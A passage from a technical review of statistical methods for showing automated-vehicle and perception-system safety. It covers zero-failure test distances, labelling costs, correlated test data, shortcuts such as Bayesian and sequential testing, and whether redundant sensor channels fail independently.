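| One death in 2.5 million hours (250 million km at 100 km/h) | 7.5 million hours | 8.5 years |
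| One severe collision in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 34 years |

ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level. Its example uses 67 percent, which would shorten the test for deaths from 750 million to about 280 million kilometres, while 99 percent would lengthen it to 1.15 billion. Betschinske and colleagues put the ratio between these two distances at 4.6, but the formula gives 4.2. They warn that others may see choosing a lower confidence level without good justification as negligence.

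The 95 percent means that a vehicle at the limit would fail such a test at least 95 times in 100. It is not the probability that the vehicle is safe, though people easily misread it that way. Even a vehicle twice as safe as the limit has only a 22 percent chance of finishing without a failure, and one ten times as safe has a 74 percent chance. A manufacturer therefore needs a vehicle far safer than the claim before the test is worth starting.

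### What one failure costs

Testers can decide beforehand to tolerate k failures. The test must then be long enough that a vehicle at the limit would have k or fewer failures with a probability of at most α:

Σ e^(−λ) × λⁱ / i! ≤ α, for i from 0 to k, where λ = A × τ

| Deaths allowed | Multiple of the average distance between deaths | Test distance at 4.0 deaths per billion km |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 750 million km |
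| 1 | 4.7 | 1.19 billion km |
| 2 | 6.3 | 1.57 billion km |
| 5 | 10.5 | 2.63 billion km |
| 10 | 17.0 | 4.24 billion km |

Allowing one death makes the test 58 percent longer, but a vehicle ten times as safe as the limit now passes 92 percent of the time.

The testers have to choose k before they start. If they plan for zero, see a death and extend the test to 1.19 billion kilometres, a vehicle at the limit gets a second chance to pass, and its overall probability of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 percent. If they keep extending the test after every death, such a vehicle will eventually pass. Betschinske and colleagues therefore hold that a failed test of this kind cannot simply continue.

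A death or a serious near miss usually leads to a change in the software, and the kilometres driven before the change then apply only to the old version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires any reliability claim to be based on tests of the same software version, and requires some road testing of every version.

### The RAND mileage figures

The best-known version of this argument is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND. They used the American rates for 2013 to calculate how far automated vehicles would have to drive to answer three questions. The times in brackets are for 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph.

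| Purpose of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no failures (95% confidence) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
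| Show that the vehicle is 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The first row is the zero-failure rule. The second requires many more miles because an estimate that precise depends on observing about 96 deaths. The third allows for chance variation, so that a test of a vehicle that really is 20 percent better has an 80 percent chance of showing the improvement. Smaller improvements need longer tests, and showing a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles.

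Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show, before vehicles go on sale, that their death rate is acceptably low. A test fleet could meet the first row's requirements for crashes and injuries, as long as its vehicles hardly ever fail.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) calls the 400 years "just silly" because nothing limits the fleet to 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. The calculation is correct, but a fleet that large would already be in public use, and the public would bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Waymo reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, and according to Fortune the total passed 270 million by June 2026. The mileage in the first cell of the table is therefore attainable, but only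 after deployment and over years in which the software changed.

The same post quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher in London, who points out that the argument is older than the RAND report. He and Bev Littlewood published it in 1993, using airliners as the example. Strigini also concedes that its central assumption, an unchanging vehicle in unchanging use, is normally wrong. The calculation is still useful as a best case, because if the mileage is too small when every mile counts fully, it is also too small when some miles count for less.

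### The cost of labelled frames

Gottschalk and colleagues converted the distance into a number of images to label. They took one frame every 1 to 10 metres, because frames taken closer together show nearly the same scene, and multiplied by the factors below. The upper distance per death includes a rough safety factor of ten, because the raw statistics overstate how many deaths the average human driver causes.

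| Factor | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per death | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m |
| Statistical factor, −ln(α) | 3.0 (95% confidence) | 9.2 (99.99%) |
| Required improvement over human drivers | 10 times | 100 times |
| Perception's share of the allowed risk | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| **Frames** | **1.5 trillion** | **23,000 trillion** |
| Labelling cost per frame | €0.775 | €22.50 |
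| **Total labelling cost** | **€1.16 trillion** | **€518,000 trillion** |

The paper's text gives the upper cost as 51,800 trillion euros, but multiplying the factors gives ten times that. The difference hardly matters, since even the lenient test would cost a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. At one megabyte per image, the lenient test set would fill 1.5 exabytes and the strict one 23,000 exabytes, compared with an estimated 33,000 exabytes for the whole internet that year. Testing for injuries instead of deaths would need roughly a hundredth of the data.

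Two of the assumptions behind the cost are open to challenge. The first is that every frame must be labelled. Gottschalk and colleagues include frames with nobody near the vehicle because fatal accidents have happened in situations that looked harmless to people, but testers could skip any frames they could prove irrelevant. The second is that people do the labelling. Software can label recordings far more cheaply, but if it misses the same unusual objects as the detector, the test will count those misses as correct.

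A labelled recording also shows only what the detector missed. Deciding which misses would have caused a death requires the same estimates of exposure, controllability and severity that a direct test was supposed to avoid.

### Why a million frames are not a million trials

The zero-failure rule counts independent trials, and frames of the same object are not independent. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of each household, and they correct for it with an effective sample size:

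effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per encounter, and ρ is the correlation between misses in the same encounter. This correlation is 0 if misses are independent and 1 if the detector either finds an object in every frame or never finds it.

Salay and colleagues analysed the approach to a stopped car, in which each encounter lasts 55 frames. At that length, a test set of a million frames contains about 18,200 encounters.

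| Correlation ρ | Effective number of trials |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 156,000 |
| 0.5 | 35,700 |
| 1 | 18,200 |

Even a weak correlation between frames makes the effective sample much smaller than the number of frames. If the detector made no errors in this test, a tester who counted frames would report a miss rate below 3 in a million. A tester who counted encounters could conclude only that the detector completely misses fewer than about 1 object in 6,000.

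In the stopped-car example, at most about 1 car in 10 million can be one the detector never finds. By the zero-failure rule, showing this takes 30 million different stopped cars. At 80 cars an hour, that is about 375,000 hours of driving, practically the same as testing the accident rate directly would take. Testing the detector for persistent misses therefore saves no driving. But people can drive the recording cars safely, and engineers can reuse the recordings to test the next detector.

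Encounters can also be correlated. If a recording car passes the same parked van every morning for a year, the data from those encounters cover only one van. If all the snow in a data set fell on three days, the effective sample size for snow is closer to three than to the number of cars in the pictures.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use a better unit than the frame. They study a monitor that either allows the vehicle's planned manoeuvre or intervenes, and they count each of its decisions as one trial, however many camera images went into it. They acknowledge that successive decisions are at best roughly independent, and their illustrative log shows why. Over six successive entries, the distance to the relevant object shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 metres in about half a second. Salako and Zhao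 (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, instead model the dependence by giving a test that follows a failed one a separate probability of failure.

### Ways to shorten the test

A draft of the standard ISO/TS 5083 suggested that cars with conditional automation, which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over, need about as much road testing as current driver assistance systems. But the usual derivation gives a test distance for these cars that is too long for any manufacturer to drive. Betschinske and colleagues, from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, therefore reviewed the known ways to reduce road testing. Continental funded the work.

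**Decomposition** replaces one rare event with a chain of more frequent ones. The ISO 21448 formula decomposes the harm that follows a hazardous behaviour, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues decompose the behaviour itself. For example, in needless emergency braking, the software first predicts a collision that will not happen, and only some of these false predictions make the car brake.

If a system makes one false prediction every 1,000 kilometres and is allowed to brake needlessly once in a million kilometres, a direct test takes 3 million kilometres. A decomposed test has to show that no more than 1 false prediction in 1,000 leads to braking. If the testers divide the 5 percent error probability equally between the two steps, they need about 3,700 false predictions without any braking, which takes 3.7 million kilometres. The decomposed test saves driving only if they can take the predictions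 from recordings made for an earlier vehicle. They must then show that the old recordings cause the same kinds of false predictions as new driving would, and Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to do so.

**Sequential tests** let testers evaluate results as they come in. Abraham Wald's classic version, published in 1945, compares how well two failure rates explain the data and stops when one fits clearly better. If the rates are one death per 250 million kilometres and one per 2.5 billion, with a 5 percent chance each of wrongly passing and wrongly failing a vehicle, a vehicle without any deaths passes after 818 million kilometres. Each death adds 640 million kilometres to that distance, and a second death within the first 461 million kilometres ends the test in failure.

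A perfect vehicle must drive slightly farther than under the zero-failure rule, but one death no longer forces a restart, provided nobody changes the vehicle. The test still assumes a constant failure rate. Both rates must be at least as strict as the requirement. Betschinske and colleagues found a published application that breaks this condition, so its test does not keep the chance of passing an unacceptable vehicle within the intended limit.

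**Bayesian statistics** combine the test results with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believes about the failure rate before the test. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the test for deaths again takes 750 million kilometres. With Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice for assessors without prior knowledge, it takes 480 million. The difference of 270 million kilometres comes entirely from the choice of prior. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics does not in itself justify a shorter test.

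**Chosen routes** take the test cars where failures are more likely. Testers can correct for the unrepresentative driving with importance sampling, a method used in simulation that weights each failure by how common its circumstances are in ordinary driving compared with the test. If junctions make up 5 percent of ordinary driving and 50 percent of the test, a failure at a junction counts as a tenth of a failure. Testers then have to know the true proportions of everything that affects the system, from road geometry to traffic and weather, and whether a feature of the route causes the failures or merely coincides with them. Betschinske and colleagues found no published road test that used the method to justify a specific reduction in testing. However, testers can safely leave out conditions in which the system is certain to be switched off.

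**Extreme value analysis** uses near misses to estimate how often crashes happen. Testers choose a measure of closeness to a crash, fit a distribution to its most extreme values and extend it to the point of collision. Suppose a car needs to brake harder than 4 m/s² once in 1,000 kilometres, harder than 5 once in 10,000 and harder than 6 once in 100,000. If the rate keeps falling tenfold with each step, the car will need more than 9 m/s², roughly the limit of its brakes, once in 100 million kilometres. Testers could make that estimate after driving a few hundred thousand kilometres.

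In studies of ordinary traffic, the method has produced crash rates consistent with accident statistics, using much less driving than the zero-failure rule requires. Betschinske and colleagues call it very promising, but the estimates depend strongly on the measure and on settings that the analyst chooses. In the braking example, if events became five times rarer with each step beyond 4 m/s², the estimate would be one crash in 3 million kilometres instead of one in 100 million.

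The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses in the data. This is plausible for a detector that finds cars slightly too late. A detector that never finds a certain kind of trailer may produce no near misses before a crash, because the vehicle drives into the trailer at full speed instead of braking late. A long record of mild near misses with other vehicles is little help in estimating how often that will happen.

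One form of simulation replays old recordings through new software, which works reasonably well until the sensors or their positions change. Betschinske and colleagues found only one claim that recordings can be converted for new sensors, in a 2021 press release that gave no details of the method. The other form simulates individual traffic scenarios and weights the results by how often each scenario occurs. This requires a sufficiently complete list of scenarios, and there is no accepted threshold for completeness.

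*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) shows that testing chosen scenarios does not always find a flaw sooner than ordinary driving does. With 1,000 tests spread evenly over 100 types of scenario, each type gets 10. If the only flaw is in a type that makes up 0.1 percent of real driving, 1,000 random samples of real driving would include that type about once, so the even spread is better. Random sampling is better if the type makes up 10 percent, because it would then be tested about 100 times.

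They also propose a test of whether a simulator is realistic enough. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). The simulator fails because these results don't establish with 95 percent confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other. An improved simulator with 58 near misses passes. But two points is a wide tolerance for a rate of about three percent. For rare failures, both samples would probably contain none, and a poor simulator could pass as easily as a good one.

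In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) combined simulation with importance sampling to test Autoware, an open-source driving system. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate, and found faults that the developers had not known about, such as unexpected stops at some roundabouts. This was an easy test of the method's efficiency, because a few days of ordinary driving, simulated or real, would be enough to expose a system that crashes every 330 miles.

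Betschinske and colleagues found that none of the approaches is both widely accepted and fully worked out, and that none can completely replace road testing. Several can be combined, but the result then depends on the assumptions of each. Redundant sensors could reduce the required testing much further if they fail independently, but Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments with neural networks cast doubt on that condition.

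### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure rule does not use anything engineers know about a vehicle before it goes on the road. An ordinary Bayesian calculation can use that knowledge, but the assessor has to supply a complete prior distribution. Few assessors can defend its exact shape, which can determine the result when the data contain no failures.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, for example 90 percent confidence that the vehicle meets its engineering goal. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim, so confidence would be at least as high under any of the others.

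For a test without failures, the worst prior is simple. It gives the vehicle a probability θ of just meeting the engineering goal ε, and a probability 1 − θ of being barely worse than the claimed rate p. A car that barely misses the claim is the hardest to tell from a good one. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is

θ × (1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ × (1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ) × (1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate in the RAND report and ε at one hundredth of that rate. The table gives the miles needed for 95 percent confidence. Their paper reports the first and fourth results, and the others follow from the same formula.

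| Prior confidence that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who gives the goal a 50 percent chance of being met needs almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles. One with 90 percent prior confidence needs a quarter of that, 69 million miles, but those miles only raise the confidence from 90 to 95 percent. The assessor already held the initial 90 percent before the car drove on a public road, as confidence in a rate of one death in 9 billion miles.

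According to Zhao and colleagues, one source of such confidence may be a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify this subsystem by conventional methods because it contains no machine learning. The assessor then determines what share of all similar systems that passed similar verification turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long use. That share, reduced somewhat out of caution, is the prior confidence. Failure-free simulation can strengthen that confidence.

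This is demanding but fair for a simple subsystem. A learned detector has no comparable history of verified designs followed over billions of miles, and a subsystem that stops the car still needs something to detect the obstacle. Betschinske and colleagues recommend treating all rates as equally likely until there is a standard way to turn expert knowledge into a prior. That would return the requirement to the zero-failure rule. For now, their approach seems the safer choice for perception, although it discards real knowledge about the rest of the vehicle.

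Strong prior confidence also makes a failure more damaging. With 90 percent prior confidence, one death raises the requirement under the same method from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. A conventional test that allows one death requires 435 million. The method must allow for the possibility that a car meeting its goal is almost perfect. A death would be so unlikely in such a car that it is strong evidence that the car misses its goal.

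In this calculation, no amount of driving can support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior chosen as the worst case for one quantity, such as the average failure rate, can be too optimistic for another. Similarly, Salako and Muhammad find that if a log records failures without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms, an assessor who tries to allow for this cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

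### Retesting after a change

Starting again after every software update is wasteful if the new version is probably at least as good as the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the old miles are worth in that case. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough for 95 percent confidence in the human rate. The assessor then states how confident they are that version B is no worse:

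| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death for B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If there is a one percent doubt that the new software version, B, is no worse than the old version, A, then B needs 19 million miles of testing, which would take RAND's fleet of 100 cars ten months. A manufacturer with a fleet of that size that updates its software every month could never finish testing one version before the next arrived. If confidence that B is no worse than A is 80 percent, B needs more than twice as many miles as A did, because A's requirement was reduced by 90 percent prior confidence in its own design, while B has only the weaker assumption that it is probably no worse than A.

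More miles with the old version, A, help only up to a point. At 80 percent confidence, a very long clean record for A eventually increases the miles that the new version, B, needs. Such a record makes it nearly certain that A is excellent, so the main remaining danger is that B is worse than A, which A's miles cannot rule out.

A change in driving conditions raises the same problem. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven in a city during autumn and winter and now needs evidence that it is safe in spring and summer. Difficult conditions make up 9 percent of the summer scenarios and 14 percent of the winter ones, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer scenarios, and the benefit of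 more winter driving levels off.

The 90 percent is again a judgement. Rain and darkness are rarer in summer, but low sun and groups of cyclists may be more common, and a detector could work well in rain but badly in glare. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the software fixed and leave updates to future work. Updates are probably harder to handle for a learned detector, because retraining can change its output for any object. Betschinske and colleagues caution that even small changes to a system can alter its behaviour considerably.

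## Redundant sensors and the assumption that they fail independently

A vehicle with two separate perception systems overlooks an object only if both miss it. Engineers call each system a channel if it includes every step from sensor to object list and can find road users without the other. Suppose each channel misses 1 object in 1,000, and the vehicle brakes if either reports an obstacle. If the misses are independent, their probabilities multiply, and the vehicle overlooks 1 object in 1,000,000.

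Testing would require far less data if sensor channels could be assumed to fail independently. For 95 percent confidence in the one-in-a-million claim, testers need about 3 million objects if they test the whole vehicle and see no failure. If they can assume independence, they need only about 3,700 objects per channel. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate the reduction for their test of a car's death rate, which takes 1.5 trillion labelled frames even on lenient assumptions. Two independent channels reduce this to 52 million frames, and three to 1.5 million.

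ISO 21448 allows this reasoning in an annex. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, a manufacturer may set weaker targets for each channel only if the channels have no failure modes in common, and only after analysing whether they are independent.

### Mobileye's camera and radar-lidar systems

The best-known industrial version comes from Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the company's paper on RSS, sets a target for automated vehicles of one at-fault accident per billion hours. Checking this directly would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

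The paper instead proposes three subsystems, each based on a different technology and engineered separately. Each one judges whether the current situation is dangerous, and the vehicle goes with the majority. Two subsystems therefore have to overlook a danger before the vehicle does, and two have to report a false danger before it brakes for nothing. This gives the bound

P(miss or false danger) ≤ 6 × c × p²

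where p is the highest probability of either error in any one subsystem. The 6 comes from three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error. The factor c says how many times more often two subsystems fail together than they would by chance, so c = 1 means independence.

With c = 1, each subsystem may fail about once in 77,000 examples. The paper therefore concludes that around 100,000 examples per subsystem can replace a billion. But c has to stay very close to 1. If testers show that each subsystem fails once in 100,000 examples, the target is met only if c is at most 1.7. This means that when one subsystem fails, another may also fail in at most 1 of 60,000 cases.

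Mobileye later built the idea into two development vehicles, one that drives on cameras alone and one that drives on radar and lidar alone. The production vehicle combines both systems. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes each system as a separate channel that has to detect everything and build its own full world model. The common practice is instead to merge all sensor data into one world model, where each sensor supplies a part that the others lack. Mobileye estimates that validating separate channels takes tens of thousands of hours, compared with hundreds of millions for merged sensors.

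Having two complete sensing channels has a practical benefit that doesn't depend on multiplying their failure rates. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the examples of mud on a camera lens and a radar disrupted by metal plates in the road. In either case, a vehicle with two complete channels can continue on the unaffected one, while a system that needs all its sensors to build one world model may be unable to cope.

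The numerical claim is harder to support. In Mobileye's *AV safety demands True Redundancy*, chief executive Amnon Shashua compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same time. MacSurfer's *Car safety* reports the arithmetic behind the claim: if each system makes a sensing error less than once in 30,000 hours, the two combined should make one less than once in about a billion hours (30,000 × 30,000). The article's objection is that nobody has established that the two systems fail independently.

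There is also a problem with the units, since hours times hours does not give hours. How often two independent failures overlap depends on how long each one lasts:

time between joint failures ≈ (time between single failures)² / (2 × duration of a failure)

For failures that last half an hour, the formula gives 900 million hours, close to Mobileye's figure. For failures of one second it gives 1.6 trillion hours, so the company's figure is conservative for brief errors. But if sensor misalignments went unnoticed for a day, two would coincide about once in 19 million hours, much more often than Mobileye's figure. The reduction that Gottschalk and colleagues calculate also depends on the distance they treat as one trial, which is a kilometre. With ten-metre stretches, the 52 million frames would become 5 million.

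### Reasons for and against independence

In its 2017 paper, Mobileye argues for independence from the physics of the sensors. It says radar works well in bad weather but can make errors around metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog, heavy rain and snow impair both cameras and lidar, but in different ways: cameras miss objects, while lidar reports false ones because particles in the air reflect its pulses. Because the bound counts misses and false dangers separately, Mobileye considers approximate independence likely. It also argues that false lidar reports in fog would make the vehicle drive slowly, so a needless emergency stop would do little harm.

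These are sensible reasons to use different sensors, but they do not show that c is below 1.7. Fog also weakens lidar pulses on their way to a distant car and back, so the lidar can miss the car at the same time as the camera. A majority vote would then reject the radar's correct detection. The paper reports no measurement of how often its subsystems fail together.

Mobileye's later statements do not close this gap. Its safety page says that separating the sensors by type increases "independence" (the quotation marks are Mobileye's), then multiplies the subsystems' chances of missing a critical object to get the overall chance. That multiplication requires complete independence, so increasing independence is not enough to justify it. In an investor presentation, Mobileye explicitly states the condition that a majority of three has an error probability of the order of p² if the errors are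 independent.

Mobileye has also moved away from relying on a failure rate alone. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) call a long time between failures critical but "not sufficient". They also require the system to eliminate unreasonable risk, and want the provider to say openly which risks it considers unreasonable.

### What a small correlation does

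The correlation ρ, which describes how misses repeat between frames, can also describe how failures coincide between channels. For two channels with the same failure probability p,

P(both fail) = ρ × p × (1 − p) + p²

With p = 1 in 1,000 and ρ = 0.6, both channels fail in about 6 cases in 10,000. That is 600 times as often as under independence, and the second channel detects only 40 percent of the objects that the first one misses. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the probability that one channel fails given that the other has failed, which makes it easier to judge. Even a correlation of 0.01 means that the second channel misses about 1 in 100 of the objects that the first one misses, instead of the 1 in 1,000 expected under independence.

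Two channels can have correlated failures even if nothing connects them. Suppose that 1 percent of objects appear in fog, where each channel misses 5 percent of them, and that each channel misses 1 in 2,000 objects in clear air. Each channel's average miss rate is then about 1 in 1,000, and multiplying the two averages predicts that both channels will miss the same object about once in a million. The actual rate is about 25 in a million, even if the channels fail independently within fog and within clear air. Engineers who know about this cause can account for it by testing the channels in fog and multiplying miss rates only within each kind of weather.

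Joint failures caused by the object itself are harder to find. Suppose each channel misses 1 object in 1,000, and 1 object in 10,000 is of a kind that neither channel ever recognizes. Such objects account for only a tenth of each channel's misses, but they make joint failures about 100 times as frequent as they would be under independence. A tyre carcass on a wet road could be such an object if it reflects little light and both development teams trained on recordings that contained no tyre carcasses. A shared power supply or map can also make joint failures more frequent, as can labels that omit the same objects from both training sets.

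Berk works on this problem at the Technical University of Munich together with the carmaker Audi. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors Considering Dependent Failures*, start with a single sensor. They use Jeffreys' prior and estimate its error rate as

estimated rate = (errors + 0.5) / test hours

A sensor has to be driven for 19.2 million hours without an error to show, with 95 percent probability, that it makes no more than one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours. If it makes one error in that time, there is a 95 percent probability that its error rate is below 2 in 10 million hours. If it snows 5 percent of the time, 960,000 of the 19.2 million hours have to be in snow.

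Berk and colleagues also calculate how wrong engineers can be if they misread a significance test. If only one in five tested systems meets the target, and a system that meets it has a 50 percent chance of passing, nearly 30 percent of the systems that pass at the 5 percent level fall short of the target.

The next case is three identical sensors with a majority vote. If the sensors fail independently, the number that fail at once follows the binomial distribution, as with coin tosses. For dependent sensors, the beta-binomial distribution is used instead. Its failure probability varies from moment to moment but is the same for all three sensors, so a difficult moment makes all three more likely to fail. At very small correlations, the beta-binomial is numerically unstable, and a related model replaces it.

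The table shows how long testers would have to drive each sensor without an error for the system to meet the target of one error in 10 million hours. Berk and colleagues report the values for correlations of 0, 0.0001 and 1, and the other values follow from their beta-binomial model.

| Correlation between sensors | Test hours per sensor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 |
| 0.01 | 570,000 |
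| 0.25 | 10.6 million |
| 0.6 | 17.3 million |
| 1 | 19.2 million |

Nearly all the reduction in testing disappears as the correlation between sensor errors rises from 0 to 0.01. If each sensor just meets the target, a correlation of 0.00001 makes system errors 7 million times as frequent as they would be if the sensors failed independently. The system would still be safe, with about 3 errors in a trillion hours. But a manufacturer that had tested each sensor for only 40 hours, assuming independence, would have no basis for its safety claim.

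The 40-hour figure also depends on a measurement cycle of 0.05 seconds, because the model counts a joint failure only if two sensors fail in the same cycle. If errors typically lasted a minute, independent sensors would need about 1,400 hours each. Berk and colleagues call their results conservative because modern fusion software will probably outperform a majority vote. That may be true for noisy measurements, but no fusion method can recover an object that none of the sensors registers. Their case study is synthetic and contains no measured correlations.

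### Why low correlation is expensive to prove

With redundant sensors, the hard part is showing that joint failures are rare, rather than that individual failures are. In the example with two channels that each miss 1 object in 1,000, testers would have to show that the second channel also misses no more than 1 in 1,000 of the objects that the first one missed. By the zero-failure rule, the second channel would have to detect all of about 3,000 objects that the first one missed. Because the first channel misses only 1 object in 1,000, collecting that many misses takes about 3 million objects, as many as a test of the whole vehicle would need.

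Gottschalk and colleagues prove this more generally. The correlation has to be about as small as the failure probability of a single channel, and an estimate of correlation from N trials has an error of roughly 1/√N, so checking the correlation takes about as many trials as the direct test. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the lenient requirement for two channels from 52 million frames to 37 billion.

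Developers can find single failures in a large fleet with less labelling by comparing the two channels, since a disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong. This comparison cannot find the joint failures on which the calculation depends, because two channels that miss the same object agree.

### Experiments with neural networks

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured how strongly the errors of different networks correlate. They trained pairs of small networks to classify images from two public collections, using handwritten letters from EMNIST and small colour photographs of animals and machines from CIFAR10. The two networks in a pair could differ in their training images, architecture and method of setting initial weights.

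| | Letters: correlation | Letters: accuracy | Photographs: correlation | Photographs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same training images | 0.71 | 91% | 0.73–0.74 | 72% |
| Different training images | 0.57–0.58 | 90% | 0.65–0.66 | 66% |

Changing the architecture or the initial weights had almost no effect on the correlation. Only using different training images lowered it, and it stayed near 0.6 even when everything differed. At that correlation, both networks were wrong on about 6.5 percent of letter images, compared with 1.1 percent if their errors were independent. When one network misread a letter, the other did too in more than 60 percent of cases.

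The researchers then checked whether image difficulty explained this. They sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were. The correlations were lowest, around 0.25, among the most uncertain images, and close to 1 where both networks were very confident. Errors made with such high confidence are probably few, and some may be mistakes in the labels. Still, they are a problem for a vehicle, because neither disagreement between the channels nor low confidence would flag the error to the planner.

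Training networks to fail independently also proved hard. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty whenever both networks favoured the same wrong answer. At its strongest, the penalty reduced the correlation for letters to below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from 91 to about 72 percent. A mild penalty lowered the correlation only to about 0.5 but improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. Another penalty produced negative correlations, but the combined networks improved less.

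Adding more networks helped less than the product rule predicts. With five networks trained on letters, at least one was right on 96 percent of images, so all five were wrong on 1 image in 25. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about 1 image in 400,000.

To imitate different sensors, the researchers showed each of five networks the same three-dimensional handwritten digit from a different angle. This worked better than any other change and lowered the average correlation to about 0.25. Training for independence lowered it further, to 0.15, but only with a penalty so strong that one network's accuracy fell to 17 percent. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that the correlations they found would reduce the required test data by a factor of ten at most.

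These experiments show that a developer cannot assume two networks fail independently just because different teams trained them on different data. As Gottschalk and colleagues say, the experiments do not give a correlation for camera and radar errors. That correlation could be lower, because a photograph and a radar echo have less in common than five views of one digit. It could also be higher, because these networks were wrong on roughly 10 to 30 percent of images, while a good detector makes only rare errors. Development removes the easy errors first, and those that remain may be exactly the ones from objects that are difficult for every sensor. Finding out which effect is stronger requires recordings in which all the sensors observe the same road users, with labels that do not come from any of them.

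### A complete calculation for a driverless freight train

Few published assessments use the redundancy argument to derive a final rate. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains*, do so for trains that run at up to 120 km/h with no staff on board. The hazard is that the detection system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. They allow this to happen once in 10 million hours, on the grounds that a freight train collision endangers few people.

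The design uses six camera channels in three modules:

1. Each module has one channel with a neural network and one with conventional image processing. It reports an obstacle if either channel does.
2. A voter compares the three modules and stops the train unless they all report a clear track.
3. The train therefore misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

Published reports on image recognition suggest that neither kind of channel misses fewer than 2 percent of obstacles today. Gleirscher and colleagues take 4 percent as their example, so a module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. They assume that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice in 24 hours, which gives

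2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ missed obstacles per hour

This is almost 300 times better than required, and they conclude that such a system could already be certified with cameras alone. They give the rate for a single module as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but their own factors give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This error does not affect the final figure.

Two statistical tests are supposed to support the inputs. The paper describes both but reports no results from either.

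Testers use the **coupon-collector test** to look for kinds of obstacle that a channel never detects. It is named after the puzzle of how many random coupons a collector must draw to get every type. Here the types are groups of images that the network treats as equivalent. Testers draw obstacle images at random until they have covered every known group, and repeat this many times. They then suppose there is one more group, made up of obstacles the network overlooks, and keep drawing until they would almost certainly have drawn from it. If no such obstacle has appeared, they conclude that the known groups are complete.

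Gleirscher and colleagues present this as an alternative to counting errors in a very large sample. But the zero-failure rule still applies, so if the hidden group makes up a share q of all obstacles, testers need about 3/q random images. The method also requires a database of every kind of obstacle in realistic proportions, including kinds nobody has thought of.

The independence test compares the two channels of a module. For every test image, an algorithm marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision. Testers then use a χ² test to check whether the two sets of pixels are statistically related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

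This test compares the pixels that two channels rely on, when it should compare their errors. Two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a snow-covered rock. The test could also reject two good channels for working properly, because both should rely on the pixels that show the obstacle. Gottschalk and colleagues applied the χ² test to the errors themselves, and it rejected independence for every pair of networks they had varied.

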